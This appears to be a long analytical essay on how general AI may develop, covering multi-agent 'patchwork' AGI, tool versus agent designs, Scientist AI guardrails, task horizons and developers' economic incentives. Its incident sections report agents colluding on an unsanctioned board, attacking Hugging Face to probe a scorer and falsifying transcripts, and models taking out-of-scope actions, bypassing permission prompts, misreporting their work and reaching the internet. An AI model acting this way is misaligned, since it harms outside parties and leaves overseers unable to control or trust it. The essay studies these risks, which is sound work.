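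His larger concession was that people in the world he describes could build dangerous superintelligent agents with relative ease, and that perhaps somebody inevitably would. In his view, language models have no goals of their own but can play human characters, including one that plans to conquer the world. He still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer a single powerful agent to an equally capable group of task-focused ones, but he thought developers would probably build powerful single agents anyway. Their current plans for highly autonomous systems suggest he was right. CAIS is therefore better as advice about how to build AI than as a forecast.

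### General ability in a network of agents

In a more recent version of the idea, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together do any task people routinely do, although no single agent can do them all. All five authors work at Google DeepMind.

For example, several AI agents could work together on a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A writes the summary. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could.

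By itself, this shows only that agents can divide up a job. The hypothesis requires networks to become general before individual agents do, which looks less likely now than when Tomašev and colleagues wrote. They noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. METR now estimates that the task length at which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. As single agents take on longer and more varied work, a network has less time to become general before its members do.

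Their economic argument is stronger. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. If a frontier model costs \$1 per task and a small one costs \$0.02, a router that sends 95% of tasks to the small model brings the average cost down to about 7 cents. OpenAI added a similar automatic router to ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in 2025. But that router chooses among OpenAI's own models, so buyers' preference for cheap, specialised systems doesn't guarantee many developers.

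How quickly a patchwork forms would depend on how easily agents can find, instruct and pay one another. Developers have begun to publish common standards for this, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it if connecting them becomes nearly effortless.

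The change might also be sudden. Somebody could make an existing network far more capable without training a new model, by introducing a better orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work and assigns it. No developer would have tested the whole network, and people might not notice that it had become general. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and to look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The network might even include people. If agents set the objectives and hired human experts for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

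### AI as normal technology

The view that AI will change the world slowly doesn't depend on how many systems there are. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They don't predict that AI will stop improving. In their September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

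*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides of the same title use language models as the example of a method and an AI code editor as the example of a product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor, and adaptation might eventually bring software tailored closely to each person. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of them. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

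If they are right, a lead of a few months is worth much less than the single-leader view assumes, because rivals would have years to catch up while hospitals, banks and ministries were still adopting the leader's first system. History offers some support for this at the level of countries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions shifted power towards the countries that spread a technology most widely through their economies, not necessarily those that pioneered it.

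Adoption figures support both sides. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a nationally representative US survey, taken less than two years after ChatGPT came out, in which 39.4% of people aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI. That is nearly double the figure for personal computers three years after their introduction. But by late 2025, according to the Pew Research Center, only 21% of US workers said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Reorganising a company around a chatbot is harder than trying one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the lack of visible economy-wide effects could mean slow integration, or could be the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend heavily on reorganising before the gains appear.

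The main dispute is over automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself within 2–10 years and will become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of its limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of those limits lie outside the AI, so a better technical design can't remove them. This is persuasive for hospitals and courts but less so for AI research, where a developer can use a new model in-house the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's later finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research counts against that. It doesn't refute their larger claim, because faster research inside one company doesn't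 yet amount to faster change outside it.

At least one of their more specific predictions already looks doubtful. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity costs the donor money, but many donors would not call it acting against their interests, so the result only partly tests the prediction.

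The two camps compare their expectations in a joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three *AI 2027* authors expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a middle position is possible, because the two sides disagree about how technology changes society as well as about timing.

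### Misuse, interactions and institutions

With many developers and many systems, safety depends less on whether one company gets one system right. A flawed service can still do harm, but other systems could detect the harm and people could replace the service. Protecting against misuse becomes more important. Drexler warns that AI services could empower bad actors, support addictive products and help people build dangerous agents. In his later reassessment, he expected the main threat to come from people who are careless, malicious or hungry for power. Dividing work among services may help such people, because somebody planning an attack could buy each step from a different supplier, and no supplier would see enough of the plan to refuse.

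A group of agents can also cause harm that tests of each agent would miss. Drexler argues that developers can easily prevent collusion between advisory systems by giving them different knowledge and roles, having them compete to find flaws in one another's proposals, and keeping them from remembering earlier rounds. Tomašev and colleagues are more worried, citing economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. Their own remedy also conflicts with Drexler's condition that systems not remember earlier rounds. They want agents to have permanent identities and reputations so that overseers can exclude those that misbehave, but a lasting record of past behaviour can also help agents collude.

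The rest of their proposal resembles financial regulation. Agents would trade inside a closed environment with controlled access to the internet and the banking system. Each agent would have a verified legal owner and, before taking on high-risk work, would put down a deposit that it would forfeit if it acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. Tomašev and colleagues also propose minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and law and insurance from outside the market. They recognise that most of this does not exist yet.

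Using several layers of defence helps because when one fails, the others may still work. If each of four layers misses 10% of dangerous events independently, all four miss only one in 10,000. But if the layers share a weakness that makes them miss the same events, all four miss one in ten. Such a shared weakness is a real possibility when many agents, and perhaps the AI systems that monitor them, are copies of the same few foundation models.

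Narayanan and Kapoor also rely mainly on safeguards outside the AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and they favour resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to harms nobody predicted. The attack on Hugging Face challenges the first claim, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out. But better limits on what those agents could reach would have been the kind of external barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

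These barriers need people to run them, and people may not keep up. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could manipulate human reviewers or overwhelm them with too many decisions. It may also be hard to say who is responsible when harm results from thousands of small transactions. Company law has a partial answer, since it can hold a firm liable as a whole. A market of agents would need somebody to run its register of identities, its gates and its emergency stop. Whoever captured those controls, whether a company, a government or the agents themselves, could switch off the safeguards or turn them against everyone else.

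## Will general AI only carry out what people specify?

People who use general AI will want to know if it keeps to its instructions, whether one developer builds it or many do. If it does, how reassuring that is will depend on how much they specify, because an instruction can cover the steps, the outcome or only a broad aim.

### Steps, outcomes and aims

Take a public library whose online catalogue needs four seconds to answer a search. The library could ask an AI system for help at any of these levels:

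| Level | Instruction | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Add an index to the database's title column, run the tests and report the new search time | Almost nothing beyond the exact form of the command |
| Outcome | Get searches under half a second, with all the tests still passing | Which method to use, what to change and what to give up for speed |
| Broad aim | Make the catalogue better for readers | What counts as better, which problems to work on, whose data to use and when to stop |

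An index lets a database find a record without reading every row. If a library gives a general AI the exact steps for adding an index to its database, a programmer can check the work line by line. But someone at the library must already know that an index is the solution, so the AI mostly saves typing.

If the library specifies the outcome, the system could add the index or rent a faster server. It could also return only the first ten results, which would pass if no test checked for the rest. AI researchers call this goal misspecification, meaning that the written goal can be read in a way its author did not intend. If the library gives only the broad aim, the system might study readers' borrowing histories to recommend books. Some librarians would call that a breach of privacy, even though the instructions did not forbid it.

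None of these instructions covers what the system may use or change, which is its authorisation. The library could give the system a very broad aim but access only to a copy of the catalogue, or specify three small steps but hand over the password to every server. People who expect general AI to do only what they specify usually assume that it will respect both the instruction and the authorisation. Most instructions will probably be about outcomes and aims rather than the steps these people may picture, because a system that can do most intellectual work is much more useful to someone who knows what they want but not how to get it.

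### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI that works like Google Maps, so that people could use its expertise and still make the decisions. He was writing in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an assessment of the organization now called MIRI, which wanted to work out how to build a powerful agent with "Friendly" goals. He put the chance that such an agent would turn out badly at over 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument for its safety.

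Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it. As Karnofsky describes them, a tool and an agent both start by finding the action $a$ with the highest score $P$, given some data $D$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(a \mid D)$$

The tool then shows the user $a^*$, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries out $a^*$. If programmers can separate calculating $a^*$ from executing it, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because it has no goal that a trick would serve. He thought AGI would probably work this way by default, since nearly all existing software could work this way.

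Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that the idea sounds safe in English but is much harder to write as a program. A planner can't try every possible action, so it has to use shortcuts, which affect the plan it finds. On hard problems, it may need to do original research. Computer scientists took about 30 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves and then write a program that solves any position in 20.

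Displaying the plan is difficult too. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could make the system choose the explanation that works best on the user, but they would have to define "best". If it means that the user ends up better off, a useful falsehood can score higher than the truth. If it means that the explanation's predictions come true, the system can score well by making self-fulfilling predictions. In both cases the program chooses its words for their effect on a person, which is what Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

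Yudkowsky also disputed that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People mainly notice the software they interact with. He wrote in a comment under Karnofsky's post that he did not rule out tools being somewhat safer.

Language models have shown each view to be partly right. A model only produces text. When it works as an agent, a separate program reads the commands in that text and runs them, so a developer could show each command to a person instead, much as Karnofsky proposed. But even if no program runs the commands, reinforcement learning can teach a model to write whatever scores well, true or not.

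### Why developers turn tools into agents

A system administrator who commented under Karnofsky's post described how tools become agents in everyday work. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once its answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator said it took long experience and many errors to learn to do this without the programs making a mess.

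The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that the same thing will happen to AI in general, partly because systems that act are worth more money. People want to be at their destination, and directions are only a means of getting there. Having a person approve each step also limits how fast the work can go. If AI accounts for a fraction $f$ of the time a job takes, and it becomes $s$ times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole job:

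$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If a person's approvals take up half the time a job needs, even an infinitely fast AI can only make the job twice as fast. The temptation to drop the approvals grows as AI improves. When the AI's work and the approvals take ten minutes each, dropping the approvals makes the job twice as fast. Once the AI needs only one minute, dropping them makes it 11 times as fast.

Checks are also less useful when the checker is worse at the job than the system. In "advanced chess", people and chess programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human player's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

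Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a question. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't address whether the agent's actions are safe.

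The argument about money is more convincing than the one about learning. Gwern's examples of useful actions include attention mechanisms, which let a neural network focus its computation on the most relevant parts of its input. These improve the network, but they don't let it open an account or rent a server. A tool could make many such internal choices and leave every decision about the outside world to people. Such a tool wouldn't satisfy a customer who wants the whole job done. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to adopt them to remain.

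### Scientist AI

Drexler wanted to limit risk by giving each AI service a bounded task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest current case for a different approach, a general system with no goals, called Scientist AI. Lead author Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's models.

They argue that an AI needs three properties to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning. A language model that has only learned to predict text isn't goal-directed, in their view, but developers usually give it goals in later training, and users can give it more in a prompt. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and could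 only estimate probabilities.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each theory $T$ gets more weight if it predicts the data $D$ well and if it is short:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\, 2^{-\ell(T)}$$

Here $\ell(T)$ is the theory's length in bits, so one extra bit halves its starting weight. To find the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$, the inference machine averages over the theories:

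$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Suppose the library's agent is about to delete a database table that looks unused, and the library asks Scientist AI whether this would destroy readers' records. One theory, with a weight of 70%, is that the table is an old copy, which makes the chance of harm 1%. Another, with a weight of 30%, is that it holds current reservations, which makes the chance 40%. The weighted average is 12.7%. If the library accepts a risk of up to 5%, Scientist AI would block the deletion, but a system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 1% and allow it.

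Bengio and colleagues would start with this kind of guardrail, which they could make by further training an existing frontier model. In the long run, they want to train a system from scratch without using reinforcement learning or teaching it to imitate people.

The design answers some of Yudkowsky's objections. Every question has a single correct probability given the theories and the data, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the user. People could ask what would happen if the system had no influence on the world, to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts. But these guarantees hold fully only with unlimited computing power. Researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than frontier models.

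One objection is that buyers will prefer agents. An agent could deliver the fast catalogue the library wants, while Scientist AI would give the library probabilities and leave it to do the work. Bengio and colleagues concede much of this, writing that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI. They also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, following its answer and feeding back the results. They want laws and international agreements as well as technical safeguards.

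The guardrail is Bengio and colleagues' best reply to the objection, because buyers could use one and keep their agents. But they say it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which could make it expensive to run. It would also raise false alarms. If an agent proposed 1,000 harmless actions during a job and the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of them, somebody would have to review ten blocked actions, and a buyer in a hurry might accept more risk to avoid that. Scientist AI is therefore more likely to become part of agent products than to replace them.

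### Longer tasks

Agents can now take on much longer tasks. METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR measures that length by how long a skilled person would need, which can differ greatly from how long the model runs. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for its GPT-5 (August 2025). It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

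METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and a correction it made in March 2026 lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. Time horizons also don't measure whether a model did only what it was authorised to do.

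Longer tasks do give a system more chances to exceed it. Suppose that each minute's worth of human work involves one choice that could break a limit, and that the model chooses wrongly 0.1% of the time. In a four-minute task, the chance of at least one violation is about 0.4%. In a 16-hour task, with 960 choices, it is

$$1 - 0.999^{960} \approx 62\%$$

To bring that back down to 0.4%, the error rate per choice would have to fall about 240-fold. This calculation treats the choices as independent, but violations probably cluster in jobs where the permitted methods don't work, as they did in OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

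### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. Even if OpenAI ran only 20,000 agents, those 700 were 3.5% of the total.

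Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. They had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale.

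The agents pursued a goal related to their instructions, getting the result that would earn them a passing score, but ignored the limits on how to get it. That is somewhat reassuring for people who worry about AI with alien purposes, but it did not protect Hugging Face. A passing score wasn't really what OpenAI wanted either, since the test was meant to measure how well the models could do the tasks.

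Bengio and colleagues describe a way this could happen, called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Getting a high score and doing the task properly usually go together, so training may not distinguish between them. But when a task is impossible, the only way to get a high score is to cheat. This explanation fits the attack but is unproven, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the earlier incidents in training.

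Their investigation had other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 long transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The attack is therefore better evidence about what developers face from their internal models than about the models customers currently get.

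A year earlier, METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described models that cheated in its evaluations although they were aware that users would not want them to. The Decoder reports that METR has since documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

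### Tests with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity scenarios before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set.

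In some runs, GPT-6 Astra took out-of-scope actions even though its instructions stated that anything not listed as in scope was unauthorised. Sometimes its reasoning described an action as out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. A clearer specification would probably not have prevented those actions, because the model had already identified them as out of scope.

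But AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so 29.2% is not the chance that a customer's agent will attack somebody. The rate of completed attacks in ordinary use depends on three quantities:

$$\text{attacks per job} = q \times a \times m$$

Here $q$ is the share of jobs that offer an opportunity like the one in the test, $a$ is the share of those in which the model would complete an attack if nothing stopped it, and $m$ is the share of such attacks that the safeguards miss. AISI's result bears only on $a$. If one job in 10,000 offered such an opportunity and the safeguards missed 10% of attacks, about three attacks per million jobs would get past them. The one in 10,000 and the 10% are invented, and the real figures could be much higher or lower.

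Even $a$ is uncertain, since AISI says signs of being in a simulation may have influenced the model. It might attack more readily because nothing seems to be at stake, or less readily because it expects to be watched. Comparing the models is more informative than the percentage alone. Under similar conditions, the newer model broke its limits more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests without safeguards also give an idea of what could happen when the safeguards fail.

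### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September after its own tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had done.

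GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it would continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within scope.

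If the library's agent meets a password prompt halfway through its work, it can stop and ask or find a way around the prompt. Asking looks lazy if a librarian would have said yes, and getting around the prompt is a violation if the librarian would have said no. Training that rewards finished tasks will encourage the agent to get around the prompt unless the score also depends on how the agent finished.

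OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can find this problem before release and act on it. We can't tell from the decision how often the model broke its limits, since OpenAI, according to Jain, sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for future versions, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. That may work, but the training could also teach a model to conceal violations if the reward depends on the model's own account of its work, which was unreliable in this case.

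Some incidents look much less like a hacking contest. Engadget also reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing websites. On 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep it off the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused other work with its most capable models. People could still stop the agent, but it had already got past a barrier that did not rely on the agent following instructions.

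## The economic incentives to build general AI quickly

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up whatever customers would have paid for the model. Until recently, outsiders had only leaks and press estimates to judge what such a decision might cost. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, which shows much more clearly how a frontier developer earns its money and how much it has promised to spend.

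Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company sold 956 million shares at \$83 each and its founders sold 23 million more. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another \$26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to more than \$107 billion. Hindustan Times's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the public offering alone raised \$81 billion, beating the record SpaceX set in June.

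Anthropic's revenue was \$4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made \$33 billion in 9 months* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was \$16.96 billion, up from \$11.56 billion in the second, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and an operating profit of \$974 million became an operating loss of \$567 million. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was \$104 billion, but \$94 billion of that was an accounting charge. The company had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and as its value rose, the notes became a larger liability on paper.

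Figures for OpenAI are less reliable because it hasn't published a prospectus. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that the Financial Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue (usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12) at close to \$50 billion at the end of September. Earlier reports had put it at about \$70 billion, apparently because they counted all the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other companies.

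### One model for many buyers

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $F$, customers give the model $N$ tasks, and running it costs $c$ per task, the average cost is

$$\frac{F}{N} + c$$

Suppose training a model costs \$2 billion and each task costs one cent to run. The average cost per task is then 21 cents for 10 billion tasks and two cents for 200 billion. A developer can reach 200 billion tasks much more easily if the same model writes code, reads contracts and answers customers' emails, so each new kind of work lowers the average cost of every task. This mainly encourages developers to build general models, and only indirectly to build them quickly.

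Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that by the end of September, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least \$100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 had brought in at least \$10 million. More than half of the customers above \$100,000 used both the platform on which businesses build their own products and at least one of Anthropic's applications, up from about 30% nine months earlier.

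Anthropic's computing costs have also fallen relative to its revenue. In 2025 it spent \$7.33 billion on computing, or about \$1.60 for every dollar of revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 its computing costs rose by \$14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of roughly \$18.8 billion, or about 57 cents per dollar of revenue. Spreading the cost of training over more customers probably explains part of the fall, but the figures combine the costs of training and running the models, so they can't show how much.

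Comparisons between AI and ordinary software have limits. An extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but Anthropic has to pay for computing power every time somebody uses Claude. In the third quarter it took on an extra \$5 billion of computing power under short-term deals, and it earned less revenue per dollar of computing than in the quarter before.

### Prices that fall within months

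The reason to hurry is clearer in the prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the factor is $k$, a capability that sells for $P_0$ today will sell after $t$ years for

$$P(t) = P_0\, k^{-t}$$

Suppose a rival matches a model four months after its release, so that $t = 1/3$. By then the model's price has fallen by 42% if $k = 5$ and by 54% if $k = 10$, although the model works as well as it did at release. By the same formula, releasing a finished model one month late costs its developer 13 to 17% of the price it could have charged.

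List prices follow the trend less closely. OpenAI charged \$30 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input for GPT-4 in March 2023 and \$1.25 for the much better GPT-5 in August 2025. The output price fell by a smaller proportion, from \$60 to \$10. Developers can also keep a price steady by improving the model they sell at that price. From Claude 3 to Claude 4.5, Anthropic charged the same \$3 per million input tokens for each new version of Claude Sonnet, its mid-sized model. Customers got a more capable model every few months at that price, and Anthropic had to keep training better models to keep charging it.

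Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that new releases drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *\$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Disappointing models may have slowed its growth in the third quarter of this year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown partly on customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and partly on how good GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after Astra's launch, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But Astra came out in September, so it can explain only the last few weeks of the quarter, and some people say that customers use less AI in the summer anyway.

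A lower price doesn't always mean lower revenue. If usage doubles when the price halves, revenue stays the same. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models, says that people then used them more, and has told investors that it may cut prices again. An overtaken model also becomes cheaper to run as algorithms become more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year in the price decline to this. The model's developer therefore loses less profit than the fall in price suggests, but still earns less than if it had stayed ahead.

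### Using AI for research instead of selling it

A developer with limited computing power has to choose between serving customers and doing research. Suppose its next model would add \$2 billion a month to revenue. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues calculate for Anthropic, six months of work takes about three and a half. The developer then earns the extra \$2 billion a month for two and a half more months, so it could give up as much as \$5 billion of sales for the faster research and still break even. It may gain again when the new model speeds up work on its successor.

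Anthropic's plans depend heavily on using AI to build AI. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for a possible future stage in which agents can build and train models themselves. Mowshowitz summarizes the company's prospectus, in his own words, as making closing the loop the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic warns investors that AI-assisted research could improve its models faster than it can develop safety measures for them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

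The calculation assumes that rivals don't speed up as well. If they do, each new model leads for a shorter time, and customers get much of the benefit through lower prices. No developer can then stop without falling behind, even though the faster research has made none of them much richer.

Some developers also act as if selling their computing power were worth more to them than using it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to \$120.5 billion for computing power, or about \$3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. If SpaceXAI expected to gain more by training its own models on those chips, it would have little reason to rent them to a competitor. It may need the money, or have more chips than its researchers can use well. Either way, AI research isn't automatically the most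 profitable use of a data centre.

### Where AI's economic value lies

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue more broadly against putting research first, because most of the gain from AI would come from having it do ordinary work in every industry. That would let the economy produce more without waiting for new inventions. Their article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which the research institute Epoch AI published in March 2025, responds to AI executives who expect the main benefits to come from faster science and technology. Research and development is a small part of the economy, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that spending on it accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988.

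Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could take over research long before other jobs. Researchers run equipment, manage projects, deal with colleagues and keep track of work that lasts for months. An AI able to do all of that could do most other jobs too, so they expect widespread automation to come before fully automated research, or at about the same time. The two later founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for automating work, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

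A developer can accept that broad automation would be worth more to the whole economy than automating AI research, and still put AI research first. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, a negligible share of the world's workforce, but speeding up their work could decide which company sells broad automation to everyone else. The wages that such automation might replace are also much larger than any research budget, with Mechanize putting wages worldwide at around \$60 trillion a year.

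The order in which AI has spread is some evidence against Erdil and Barnett's second point. METR found a large speed-up in Anthropic's research when most US workers still did little or none of their work with AI. But that research is mostly done on computers, where AI is strongest, and people still direct it. Even if Erdil and Barnett are wrong about AI research, they could be right about biology or engineering, where someone has to build and test physical things.

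### Spending that needs much larger revenue

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than \$210 billion on data centres, chips and other capital in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. He also collected their plans for the full year:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | \$200 billion | \$220 billion |
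| Google | \$175–185 billion | \$195–205 billion |
| Meta | \$115–135 billion | \$135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over \$140 billion (estimate) | \$170 billion |
| Total | over \$640 billion | \$720–740 billion |

Some of this spending is for ordinary cloud services rather than AI. But the companies can no longer easily pay for it out of current income. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had \$36.4 billion left after capital spending. A year later they were \$45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли \$900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Bank of America thinks spending by the largest data-centre owners could reach \$1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

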